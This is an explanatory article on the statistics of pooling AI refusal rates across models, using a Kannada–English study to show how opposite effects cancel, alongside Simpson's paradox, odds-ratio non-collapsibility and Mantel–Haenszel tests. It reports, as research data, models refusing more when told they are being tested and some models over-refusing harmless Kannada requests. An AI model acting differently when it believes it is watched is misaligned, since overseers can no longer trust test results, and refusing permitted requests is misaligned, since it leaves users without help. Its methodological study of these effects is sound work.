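# When pooling safety results across models and conditions hides opposite-direction effects

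## Background: comparing safety rates and combining the comparisons

AI developers and outside researchers largely measure the safety of language models by sending them harmful requests, classifying each response as a refusal or not, and reporting the share of refusals, called the refusal rate. In many studies, researchers then change one thing, such as the language of the requests or an instruction placed before them, and measure the rate again. Each of the two settings is a condition. When a study covers several models, researchers often pool the results, which means they compute a single effect of the change from all the models together.

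Pooling comes from medicine and other sciences in which many small studies address the same question. It gives a more precise answer when the effects are similar, but it can mislead when a change makes some models refuse more and others refuse less. The increases and decreases offset each other, so the pooled effect can be near zero. Statisticians call such opposite-direction effects a qualitative interaction.

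Safety reports routinely combine results into a single figure. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the document of test results that accompanies a release), Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 percentage points, for the model without a system prompt. This rate combined results from seven languages and 16 policy areas. The rate for Claude Opus 5 was 96.34%. Most of the gap came from one policy area, illegal substances, but the two overall rates don't show this.

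### A test in Kannada and English

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) provides a small and unusually clear case of opposite-direction effects. It studies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, in English and five Indian languages. Claude Opus translated 199 harmful English prompts from an existing dataset into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) then answered each version once: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Sarvam-M, which its developer trained specially for Indian languages.

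The researchers placed one of five short texts, or cues, before each prompt. Some cues told the model that it was being tested, and these made it refuse more often. The comparison of languages needs only the plainest cue, "deploy", which is the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" in the language of the prompt.

Another AI model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, judged whether each response was a refusal, without information about which model or cue had produced it. Garg and colleagues checked this judge against a second AI judge and against native speakers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For Kannada, kappa was 0.90 with the second judge and 0.88 with the native speaker, so judging errors are unlikely to explain differences of ten or twenty points. Truncation is a more serious problem, because Qwen2.5-72B ran out of its allowed length in 21.6%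 of its Kannada responses to harmful prompts and in none of its English ones, and the judge labelled the cut-off answers like any others. Truncation could explain some of that model's language gap, but the published figures do not show how much.

### The effect on one model

The results for one model under two conditions fit into a 2×2 table, with the conditions as rows and the outcomes as columns. Here is the one for Gemma-3-27B:

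| Condition | Refused | Did not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 185 | 14 | 199 |
| English | 143 | 56 | 199 |

Garg and colleagues published percentages (93.0% and 71.9%), so the counts are reconstructed from those. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) caution that the right denominator is not always clear in such cases (*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the handbook that medical reviewers use). Here, 199 is a fairly safe choice because all the "deploy" percentages for Kannada and English match whole numbers out of 199, and so do the changes between cues that Garg and colleagues list for the same models.

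The simplest effect measure is the risk difference, which is one rate minus the other. "Risk" is the medical word for the probability of any outcome, good or bad. For Gemma the difference is 93.0 − 71.9, or about +21 percentage points, which means the model refused far more often in Kannada. The risk difference is easy to read, but the starting rate limits how large it can be. A model that already refuses 93% of requests cannot gain more than 7 points.

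The odds ratio avoids that ceiling. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. Gemma's odds of refusing were 185/14 = 13.2 in Kannada and 143/56 = 2.55 in English, so the odds ratio is 13.2/2.55, about 5.2. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that Kannada lowered the odds of refusal. The ratio of the two refusal rates is only 1.3. Higgins and colleagues note that people often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates, and that this error matters most when the outcome is frequent, as refusals are here.

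One reason not to use the ratio of rates is that it depends on which outcome is counted. Counting refusals gives a ratio of 1.3, while counting failures to refuse in the same data gives 14/56, or 0.25, which looks like a much larger effect. Switching the outcome only inverts the odds ratio (5.2 becomes 0.19) and changes the sign of the risk difference, so the choice makes no important difference to either measure.

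Statisticians calculate with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. Halving and doubling the odds should cancel out, but as Higgins and colleagues point out, the two odds ratios (0.5 and 2) average to 1.25. Their logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, average to 0, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1, meaning no difference in odds. Gemma's log odds ratio is +1.64.

### Uncertainty

Another 199 harmful prompts would have produced somewhat different rates. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value because of such chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary stock of questions, and for a yes-or-no outcome gives the standard error of a rate *p* over *n* questions as

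√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Gemma in English, the standard error is √(0.719 × 0.281/199), or 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, from 65.6% to 78.1%. The 95% describes the procedure. If researchers drew fresh sets of prompts many times and built an interval from each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a high proportion of people overstate how certain it is that a single interval contains the true value.

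For a difference between two independent rates, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the root. That gives 3.7 points for Gemma's language difference, and an interval from about +14 to +28. For the log odds ratio the usual approximation adds up the reciprocals of the four counts in the 2×2 table:

√(1/185 + 1/14 + 1/143 + 1/56) = 0.32.

The interval runs from 1.02 to 2.27 on the log scale, or from 2.8 to 9.7 as an odds ratio.

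These formulas treat the Kannada and English prompts as unrelated sets, but every Kannada prompt has an English version, and a model that refuses a request in one language tends to refuse it in the other. Miller shows that a paired analysis, which uses the difference on each question, usually yields a smaller standard error because of this correlation. We cannot tell from the published percentages which prompts Gemma refused in both languages, but Garg and colleagues estimate the correlation between responses to the same harmful prompt at 0.45, averaged over models, languages and cues. If that correlation held for this comparison, Gemma's standard error would fall from 3.7 points to about 2.9. The unpaired intervals for individual models are therefore probably too wide.

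Pooling the models creates the opposite danger, a standard error that is too small. All four models answered the same 199 prompts, so their 796 responses in each language contain less information than responses to 796 different prompts would. Miller calls such related observations clusters, and found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small.

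### Four models, two directions

Each of the four models has its own 2×2 table, so the data have four strata, or groups within which we make the comparison separately. The intervals below use the simple unpaired formulas.

| Model | Refusals in Kannada (of 199) | Refusals in English (of 199) | Risk difference, points (95% interval) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 185 (93.0%) | 143 (71.9%) | +21.1 (+13.9 to +28.3) | 5.17 (2.77 to 9.67) |
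| Qwen3-32B | 127 (63.8%) | 161 (80.9%) | −17.1 (−25.7 to −8.5) | 0.42 (0.26 to 0.66) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 131 (65.8%) | 151 (75.9%) | −10.1 (−18.9 to −1.2) | 0.61 (0.40 to 0.95) |
| Sarvam-M | 155 (77.9%) | 164 (82.4%) | −4.5 (−12.3 to +3.3) | 0.75 (0.46 to 1.23) |

Gemma refused much more often in Kannada. Both Qwen models refused less often, and Qwen3-32B's drop was nearly as large as Gemma's rise. Sarvam-M also refused less often, but the interval for its change includes zero, so these data alone are not enough to tell whether language affects its refusal rate.

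Pooling the four models hides almost all of these differences. Together they refused 598 of 796 requests in Kannada (75.1%) and 619 of 796 in English (77.8%). The difference is −2.6 points, and even the naive interval, from −6.8 to +1.5, includes zero. Translation into Kannada affects safety in opposite directions for Gemma and Qwen3-32B, but a reader who saw only the totals would conclude that it makes little difference.

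A higher refusal rate is not always better. Gemma also refused 14.5% of harmless requests in Kannada, against 1.0% in English, so some of its apparent caution may be a general reluctance to answer in Kannada. Such reluctance cannot fully explain the language gap, since the other three models also refused more harmless requests in Kannada than in English, but fewer harmful ones.

The opposite effects also cancel in the regression that Garg and colleagues fitted to all four models and all five cues, which gave an odds ratio of 0.97 for Kannada against English, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.20. Their separate fits gave odds ratios of 5.31 for Gemma and 0.59 for Qwen3-32B. In a note beneath the pooled results, they caution that the language figures average opposite effects and refer readers to the results by model.

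### Three ways to combine the models

The most obvious method is to add up the raw counts, as above. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, which compares methods for combining medical studies, calls the result a collapsed table and notes that this method assumes the same underlying risk in every study, which is rarely true. The more responses a model contributes, the more it influences the total. If Gemma had answered ten times as many prompts in each language at the same rates, the total would have moved from −2.6 points to about +13.8 without any model behaving differently.

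The standard approach in meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, keeps the strata apart for longer. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe two stages. First comes an effect for each study (here, each model), and then a weighted average of those effects:

pooled effect = Σ(*wᵢ* × *yᵢ*) / Σ*wᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is the effect in stratum *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. A common choice of weight is 1 divided by the squared standard error, so that precise estimates count for more. Mantel–Haenszel pooling follows the same plan with other weights.

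One can also set every weight in the same formula to 1, which averages the models equally, however much data each one has.

| Way of combining | Risk difference, points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up raw counts | −2.6 | 0.86 |
| Weighting effects by precision | −0.4 | 0.80 |
| Averaging the models equally | −2.6 | 1.00 |

The last two odds ratios are averages of logarithms, converted back to odds ratios. The first and third risk differences match only because every model answered the same number of prompts.

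The precision-weighted row has the risk difference closest to zero but the odds ratio furthest from 1, because only 14 of Gemma's Kannada responses were not refusals. A rate near 100% has a small standard error in percentage points, so on that scale Gemma gets the largest weight of the four models, 31%. But odds with only 14 cases in the denominator are imprecise, so on the log-odds scale Gemma gets the smallest weight, 15%, and the three models with effects in the opposite direction dominate the pooled result. If all four models had responded to Kannada in the same way, the choice of weights would hardly matter.

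All six entries in that table are arithmetically correct, but they measure different quantities. Statisticians call the quantity that an estimate is meant to measure its estimand. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates in AI safety testing, argues that two rates are comparable only if their estimands are. Its example is a medical study that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. A larger sample would narrow the confidence intervals but would not make the comparison meaningful.

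Even one model's score on one test can be interpreted in two ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and their uncertainty is calculated differently.

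Combining results from several models requires specifying a second population, the models. The combined figure of −2.6 points describes an equal mixture of these four models on these 199 prompts. Someone who runs a Kannada service on Qwen3-32B needs that model's figure, −17.1 points. A regulator might want an average over the models Kannada speakers use, weighted by use, and a developer might want a forecast for an untested model.

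## Cancellation, Simpson's paradox and non-collapsible odds ratios

Researchers often use the term "Simpson's paradox" for any case where a pooled result disagrees with the results for separate groups. This covers at least three different problems, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. In cancellation, opposite effects on different models average out, as happened in the Kannada test. In Simpson's paradox proper, the change shifts every model in the same direction, but the pooled result shifts in the opposite direction because the two conditions contain different mixes of models. Non-collapsibility is a mathematical property of odds ratios. The pooled odds ratio can differ from the odds ratios for individual models even when those are all identical and both conditions contain the same mix of models.

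### Cancellation

Suppose a new system prompt raises one model's refusal rate from 60% to 80% and lowers another's from 80% to 60%, with 100 harmful requests per model in each condition. Without the prompt, the two models refuse 60 + 80 = 140 of 200 requests. With it, they refuse 80 + 60 = 140. The effects are +20 and −20 points, and the combined effect is zero.

A stratified analysis that averages the effects measured in each model does not help, because the average of +20 and −20 is still zero. The zero is not biased, because it is the correct average effect of the prompt across an equal mix of these two models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defends such averages as genuine effects for a whole population, even where the cause has the opposite effect in many subpopulations. But as with the Kannada total, the result depends on the mix, and here it could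 be anywhere between −20 and +20 points.

Cancellation shows up as effects that point in opposite directions by more than chance would explain, like those of Gemma and Qwen3-32B in Kannada. The remedy is to report each model's effect separately and not use the average to describe any of them.

In *Is Pooling Fooling?*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2015) discusses a similar problem with drug trials that pool several doses. If the pooled doses cause no more side effects than a placebo, he finds this reassuring about the lowest dose but unacceptable as proof that the highest is safe. Because doses are ordered, readers know to worry most about the highest one. AI models have no such order, so a pooled effect near zero doesn't show which model, if any, became less safe.

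Effects can also cancel within one model. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, imagine a population in which half the members respond only if treated and the other half only if untreated. The response rate is 50% either way, although the treatment changes every member's outcome. A model could likewise refuse 100 of 200 requests before a change and the other 100 after it. To detect this, researchers have to count the requests on which the outcome switched. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) includes such counts for quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits.

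### Simpson's paradox

In the next example, a change makes both models safer, but the researchers tested the models in very unequal numbers. The table counts safe responses.

| | With the change | Without the change | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | +5 |
| Model B | 540 of 900 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | +10 |
| Total | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | −22.5 |

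Model A is much safer than model B. It supplies 90% of the responses without the change and 10% of those with it, so the bottom row mostly compares model B with model A.

Greenland and colleagues split such a difference into a true effect and a bias. With the change, the mix is 10% model A and 90% model B. Without the change, this mix would have been safe 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54% of the time, so the true effect of the change is an improvement of 63.5 − 54 = 9.5 points. The bias is 54 − 86 = −32 points and comes entirely from the different mix. This kind of bias is called confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something besides the change and that difference distorts the comparison.

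Stratifying does work here, because any weighted average of +5 and +10 lies between them. Equal weights give +7.5. The unequal numbers of responses would not have caused a reversal if both models had been equally safe to begin with. A reversal can occur when the share of responses in each condition and the underlying rates both differ between models, so both are worth checking.

Edward Simpson's 1951 example was milder. Half of the treated patients (20 of 40) and half of the untreated patients (6 of 12) recovered. But the treated did better among both men (8 of 13, against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27, against 2 of 5). Pooling hid this because women recovered less often and made up most of the treated group but a minority of the untreated one. According to *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013), Cohen and Nagel had noted a full reversal in 1934, and Blyth introduced the word "paradox"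 in 1972.

Pearl defines Simpson's paradox as a pooled association that reverses in every subgroup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing it with interaction, where the effect merely differs between subgroups. The Kannada results are not an example by Pearl's definition, because Gemma's results moved in the opposite direction from the other models'.

Many authors use the name "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, applies it to correlations that are positive in some models and negative in others, and *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to increases in bias that appear in certain contexts but not in the aggregate. This usage has some precedent in Simpson's own algebra, which, as Greenland and colleagues point out, dealt with any inequality between the total and the subgroups, not only with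 reversals. Still, the label can mislead, because a reader who knows the standard remedy for Simpson's paradox may compute a stratified average and believe that the problem is solved.

Stratifying can also do harm if the change being studied affects the strata. In Pearl's example, a treatment alters blood pressure, so comparing only patients with the same blood pressure afterwards removes part of the treatment's effect. Stratifying by model is safe because a model's identity does not depend on the language of the prompt. Stratifying by whether a response was complete would be riskier in the Kannada data, because the language influenced how often Qwen2.5-72B ran out of space.

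### Adding up side effects across drug trials

Drug safety provides the best-known warnings against adding up raw counts. In *Pooling, meta-analysis, and the evaluation of drug safety*, Lièvre, Cucherat and Leizorovicz (2002) criticised the summaries that companies submitted to regulators, which usually added up side effects across all trials. Because real submissions were confidential, they invented a typical one with six trials. Four small trials compared a new drug with a placebo in patients at high risk of an adverse event, and two larger ones compared it with an existing drug in patients at low risk.

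| | New drug | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Four placebo trials | 34 of 1,460 (2.33%) | 19 of 1,460 (1.30%) |
| Two trials against the existing drug | 11 of 2,000 (0.55%) | 5 of 2,000 (0.25%) |
| Everyone who took the new drug | 45 of 3,460 (1.30%) | |

Adding up the trials' counts gives the new drug a rate of 1.30%, the same as the placebo's, so the drug looks harmless. Lièvre and colleagues instead compared the groups within each trial and combined the ratios, and found that the new drug carried 1.78 times the placebo's risk, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.12. In the comparison with the existing drug, adding up the counts overstated the new drug's risk. It gave 5.2 times the existing drug's risk, while the trial-by-trial analysis gave 2.2 times, with an interval from 0.76 to 6.32, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

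The low-risk patients diluted the new drug's rate but not the placebo's. Pooling only the four placebo trials would have barely distorted the result, because each had groups of equal size. Their totals, 34 events against 19, give a ratio of 1.79. The same mistake could easily occur in an AI safety report that pooled all runs of a new model, including runs on easy test sets that were never used to test the older model.

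A meta-analysis of 42 trials found that rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, raised the odds of a heart attack, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (interval 1.03 to 1.98). In *Simpson's paradox visualized*, Rücker and Schumacher (2008) added up the patients from the same trials and got 86 heart attacks among 15,556 patients on the drug and 72 among 12,277 control patients, an odds ratio of 0.94, which would suggest slight protection. All the trials assigned patients at random, but many put far more patients on rosiglitazone than in the control group, and those trials tended to have few heart attacks, partly because they were short.

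Neither figure establishes how dangerous the drug was. The interval around 0.94 runs from 0.69 to 1.29, and a reanalysis with other methods produced odds ratios between 1.26 and 1.36, most of them not statistically significant. The case does show that the usual measures of heterogeneity can miss this problem. Rücker and Schumacher found no sign of it in tau² or I², which describe how much the effects differ between trials, because it arose from the group sizes and baseline risks.

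Outright reversals seem to be uncommon. Rücker and Schumacher checked 157 other meta-analyses and found that adding up the results changed the sign of the effect in nine, none of which had shown a significant effect. But this count leaves out distortions in the size of an effect, like the inflated ratio of 5.2 in the invented submission.

### Non-collapsible odds ratios

A pooled odds ratio can differ from the odds ratios within the strata even when nothing is wrong with the data. In this example, each model answers the same number of prompts in both conditions.

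| | With the change | Without the change | Risk difference, points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | +30 | 4.00 |
| Model B | 50% | 20% | +30 | 4.00 |
| Both together | 65% | 35% | +30 | 3.45 |

The change multiplies the odds by 4 in both models, but it multiplies the combined odds by only (65/35)/(35/65) = 3.45. There is no confounding, because both conditions contain the same mix of models. Statisticians call a measure collapsible if a value shared by all the strata also holds for the pooled data. In a balanced comparison like this one, the risk difference is collapsible but the odds ratio is not.

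The combined odds ratio is smaller than either model's because combining the models averages their rates, and odds do not rise in proportion to rates. Model A goes from 50% to 80% and model B from 20% to 50%, so the combined rate goes from 35% to 65%. All three gains are 30 points, but a gain of that size multiplies the odds least when it is centered on 50%, as the combined one is.

The discrepancy grows with the distance between the models' starting rates, as *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) demonstrates. If one model refused 5% of requests at the start and the other 95%, an odds ratio of 4 in each would shrink to 1.38 when pooled, but it would not fall below 1. Greenland and colleagues note that in a balanced comparison like this, the odds ratios within the strata are always farther from 1 than the pooled odds ratio. *Rothman diagrams*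 (2023) adds that confounding and differing effects reverse the direction of an estimate much more easily than non-collapsibility does. A reversal therefore needs another explanation.

Non-collapsibility is the likely explanation when the models have similar odds ratios, the total odds ratio is closer to 1, and the total risk difference is still an ordinary average of the models' risk differences. One remedy is to report the risk difference. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, provide weights that combine the effects in the strata into the total effect for risk differences and ratios of rates, and prove that no such general weights exist for odds ratios. Another remedy is to report the odds ratio and state whether it applies to a single model or to the mixture. In the table above, 4 describes the effect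 on a single model's odds and 3.45 the effect on the mixture's odds. Greenland and colleagues reject the common description of the mixture's odds ratio as biased. The error is to read it as the effect on a single model's odds.

Comparing the total odds ratio with those in the strata is also an unreliable test for confounding. Greenland and colleagues construct a case with no confounding in which the odds ratio is 2.67 in both strata and 2.25 in the total. They then enlarge one stratum of the untreated group from 1,000 people to 1,500, which introduces confounding and raises the total to 2.67. The total now matches the strata, but the true odds ratio for the treated population is still 2.25.

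### Why crossing the design leaves cancellation

In a fully crossed evaluation like the Kannada test, every model answers every prompt in both conditions, so each model makes up the same share of the responses in both. If *wᵢ* is the share of model *i*, and *pᵢ₁* and *pᵢ₀* are its rates with and without the change, the difference between the totals is

Σ*wᵢpᵢ₁* − Σ*wᵢpᵢ₀* = Σ*wᵢ*(*pᵢ₁* − *pᵢ₀*).

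If every model improves, every term on the right is positive and so is the sum, which makes Simpson's paradox impossible. The right side does not follow from the left in the Simpson example above, because model A's share was 0.1 in one condition and 0.9 in the other. Some terms can still be positive and others negative, so effects can still cancel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Simpson's paradox does not arise when the ratio between the conditions is the same in every stratum, so the models can answer different numbers of prompts. Giving Gemma extra prompts in both languages, in that same ratio, would not cause the paradox, but it would change how the conflicting effects average out.

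Crossing protects against imbalance better than random assignment, which balances the groups only on average and can leave large imbalances in a small study. It also ensures that both conditions contain equally difficult requests. However, the imbalance returns if researchers discard errors and timeouts, and these are more frequent for one model in one condition.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* shows that opposite effects can cancel when pooled, even in a matched design. One test used 210 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B refused more of them than the 16-bit original did, while the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B refused fewer. Because the prompts were the same throughout, unequal numbers of prompts cannot explain why the effects went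 in opposite directions.

Odds ratios are still non-collapsible in a crossed design. *Rothman diagrams* attributes differences between a pooled result and the results within its strata to some combination of confounding, differing effects and non-collapsibility. The Kannada odds ratio was 0.86 from the raw counts but 1.00 as an equal average of the four models. The crossed design rules out confounding by model, which leaves differing effects and non-collapsibility to explain the gap.

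## The Mantel–Haenszel estimate and the assumption of one common effect

A researcher who wants a single odds ratio for the Kannada data without adding up the raw counts will probably use the Mantel–Haenszel estimate. In 1954, William Cochran published a test for combining several 2×2 tables. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel developed the approach further in a 1959 paper on retrospective studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. Their estimate is still a standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes. It is usually presented as an estimate of one odds ratio shared by all the strata, but the four models in the Kannada test plainly do not share one.

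### The formula and its weights

Label the four counts in each model's table as follows, with *n* for their total:

| | Refused | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Kannada | *a* | *b* |
| English | *c* | *d* |

The odds ratio for one model is *ad*/*bc*. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate adds up the top and the bottom of that fraction separately before dividing:

OR = Σ(*aᵢdᵢ*/*nᵢ*) / Σ(*bᵢcᵢ*/*nᵢ*).

Here *n* is 398 for every model.

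| Model | *ad*/*n* | *bc*/*n* | Odds ratio | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.0 | 5.0 | 5.17 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.1 | 29.1 | 0.42 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.8 | 25.8 | 0.61 | 33% |
| Sarvam-M | 13.6 | 18.1 | 0.75 | 23% |
| Sum | 67.6 | 78.1 | 0.87 | |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula. In *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018) write the estimate as an average of the strata's odds ratios, weighted by *bc*/*n*. These weights make sense when the true odds ratio is close to 1, because *bc*/*n* is then nearly the same as 1 divided by the squared standard error of the log odds ratio. The formula therefore gives more weight to the more precise strata without requiring a standard error to be calculated.

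When the odds ratios are far from 1, the weights are harder to justify. Gemma gets only 6% of the weight because its *b* is 14, but its odds ratio is so large that it still contributes 0.33 to the estimate of 0.87. Swapping the two languages inverts the estimate, from 0.87 to 1.16, but the new estimate averages the inverted odds ratios with weights *ad*/*n*, and Gemma's share of the weight becomes 39%. So the shares aren't a useful measure of a model's importance.

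For the standard error, most software uses a formula that Robins, Breslow and Greenland published in 1986. Write *r* for *ad*/*n* and *s* for *bc*/*n* in each model, *R* and *S* for their sums, *p* for (*a* + *d*)/*n* and *q* for (*b* + *c*)/*n*. The variance of the log of the estimate is then

Σ*pr*/(2*R*²) + Σ(*ps* + *qr*)/(2*RS*) + Σ*qs*/(2*S*²).

For the four models this comes to 0.0038 + 0.0065 + 0.0035 = 0.0138, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.117. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.09, which includes 1 but only one of the four models' own odds ratios, Sarvam-M's. The formula works both for a few large tables and for many tiny ones. It does not account for all four models having answered the same prompts.

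### A test that adds up signed differences

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test checks whether the condition and the outcome are related when the strata are kept separate. For each stratum, it compares the observed count *a* with the count expected if the condition made no difference. Gemma refused 328 requests, and half of its responses were in Kannada, so we would expect 164 Kannada refusals. It made 185, which is 21 more than expected. The other three models made 17, 10 and 4.5 fewer than expected.

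The test adds these differences up with their signs, squares the sum and divides by the sum of the variances. With row totals *m₁* and *m₂* and column totals *t₁* and *t₂*, the variance in one stratum is *m₁m₂t₁t₂*/(*n*²(*n* − 1)), and for the four models the variances add up to 70.9. So the test statistic is

(21 − 17 − 10 − 4.5)² / 70.9 = 10.5² / 70.9 = 1.56.

If language made no difference to any model, a value at least this large would occur about 21% of the time (*p* = 0.21). The usual continuity correction, which subtracts 0.5 from the sum before squaring, lowers the statistic to 1.41.

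If the same four differences had all pointed in the same direction, their sum would have been 52.5 and the statistic 38.9, with a *p*-value below one in a billion. The data contain equally strong evidence that language matters in both cases, but the test adds the differences before squaring, so opposite effects cancel. Adding prompts does not reliably fix this, because the test's power depends on how far the sum is from zero. With perfectly balanced effects, no number of prompts would be enough.

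Squaring the differences before adding them avoids the problem. Dividing each model's squared difference by its own variance gives 30.5 for Gemma, 14.5 for Qwen3-32B, 4.9 for Qwen2.5-72B and 1.3 for Sarvam-M, for a total of 51.1. If there were no effect in any model, this total would follow a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 4. The observed total is far larger, so we can reject that hypothesis.

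Rice and colleagues distinguish the strong null, that the effect is zero in every stratum, from the weak null, that some weighted average of the effects is zero. A significant Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel result is evidence against both, but a non-significant one, like the *p*-value of 0.21 here, is compatible with large effects in every model. Citing such a result in an evaluation report as evidence that "language had no effect" confuses the weak null with the strong null.

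### Testing whether the odds ratios are equal

The Breslow–Day test checks the assumption of one common odds ratio. For each model, it compares the observed number of Kannada refusals with the number we would expect if the model's true odds ratio were the pooled estimate, 0.87, and its totals stayed the same.

| Model | Expected Kannada refusals at 0.87 | Observed | Contribution to the statistic |
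|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 161.9 | 185 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 141.1 | 127 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 138.0 | 131 | 2.4 |
| Sarvam-M | 157.2 | 155 | 0.3 |

Each contribution is the squared gap divided by its variance, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel. The contributions sum to 49.8. Four strata give 3 degrees of freedom, and a sum this large would occur less than once in a billion tries if the odds ratios were equal.

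Robert Tarone showed in 1985 that the Breslow–Day statistic is slightly too large when it relies on the Mantel–Haenszel estimate, and he derived a correction to subtract from it. For these data the correction is about 0.001. *Meta-Analysis via the Mantel-Haenszel Method*, a manual page for the common statistics package metafor, includes Tarone's version of the test, which the package reports in the same output as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. So a researcher who computes the pooled odds ratio with this software also sees a test of whether the odds ratio differs across strata.

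These tests can easily miss real differences when there are few prompts, so a non-significant result doesn't establish that the odds ratios are equal. They also detect any inequality, not just opposite directions. With large enough samples, they would reject equality for odds ratios of 2, 4 and 8, even though all three models had become safer.

### Treating each prompt as a stratum

So far each stratum has been a model. But in a paired design like this one we can also make each prompt a stratum of its own for each model, with just two responses in it, one per condition. Then *n* is 2 and there are only four possible tables. If the model refused both versions or neither, both *ad* and *bc* are zero and the prompt drops out. If it refused only in the first condition, the prompt adds 1/2 to the top of the fraction, and if it refused only in the second, 1/2 to the bottom. The estimate therefore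 reduces to

(prompts refused only in the first condition) / (prompts refused only in the second).

In statistics, the prompts that switch are called discordant pairs. If *k* switch in one direction and *e* in the other, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic becomes (*k* − *e*)²/(*k* + *e*), which is the statistic for McNemar's test for paired data.

Garg and colleagues report discordant pairs for their main comparison, between the plain cue and the cue that openly announces a safety test. In Kannada, Qwen2.5-72B refused 48 prompts only when told about the test and 3 only when not told. The ratio of these counts is 16, whereas the ordinary 2×2 table for the same responses gives an odds ratio of 4.0. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because odds ratios are non-collapsible. The 16 applies to a given prompt, and the 4.0 applies to the whole mixture of easy and hard prompts. The refusal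 rate changes by +22.6 percentage points either way. A reader who compares odds ratios from two studies needs to know what the strata were.

The prompt-level version also works well when counts are lopsided. Gemma's response changed on 10 Kannada prompts and Qwen3-32B's on 50, always towards refusal, so neither model has a finite ratio. Together, the four models switched towards refusal 134 times and away from it 6 times, a ratio of 22. Every model refused more often when told about the test, so pooling doesn't hide opposite effects here.

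Opposite effects can still cancel when prompts are paired. Suppose one model switches towards refusal on 30 prompts and away from it on 10, and another does the reverse. The pooled ratio is 40/40 = 1. Garg and colleagues do not tabulate the switches for Kannada compared with English, but their totals limit the possible counts. Gemma must have refused at least 42 prompts only in Kannada, and across all four models the prompts refused only in English outnumber those refused only in Kannada by 21. The possible counts give a pooled ratio between 0.67 and 0.89, which describes Gemma no better than 0.87 did.

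### Models that never fail

Suppose a fifth model had refused all 199 requests in both languages. Both *b* and *d* would be zero, so the model would add nothing to either sum, and the estimate and its interval would not change. The test would not change either, because the model's difference and its variance would both be zero. Cochrane, which publishes the handbook for medical reviewers, likewise advises that studies with no events contribute no information about an odds ratio or a ratio of rates.

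Medical researchers often encounter this when they study rare side effects. Rice and Hansen (2024), in *Exact meta-analysis for 2×2 tables with rare outcomes*, list 48 trials of rosiglitazone, six more than the meta-analysis described earlier. Ten of the 48 had no heart attacks in either group, so they don't affect the odds ratio.

This distorts AI safety results in particular, because the strata that drop out are the safest models. If six of ten models never failed, the pooled odds ratio describes only the other four. It may be a good estimate of how the odds change in models that sometimes fail, but a reader will probably assume it covers all ten. The risk difference does count models that never failed, as evidence of little or no change. A perfect score on 199 prompts provides such evidence because it makes a true failure rate above about 1.5% unlikely. Adding the fifth model would shrink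 the average difference between Kannada and English from −2.6 points to −2.1. A report that pools odds ratios should therefore include the number of models that had no failures in either condition.

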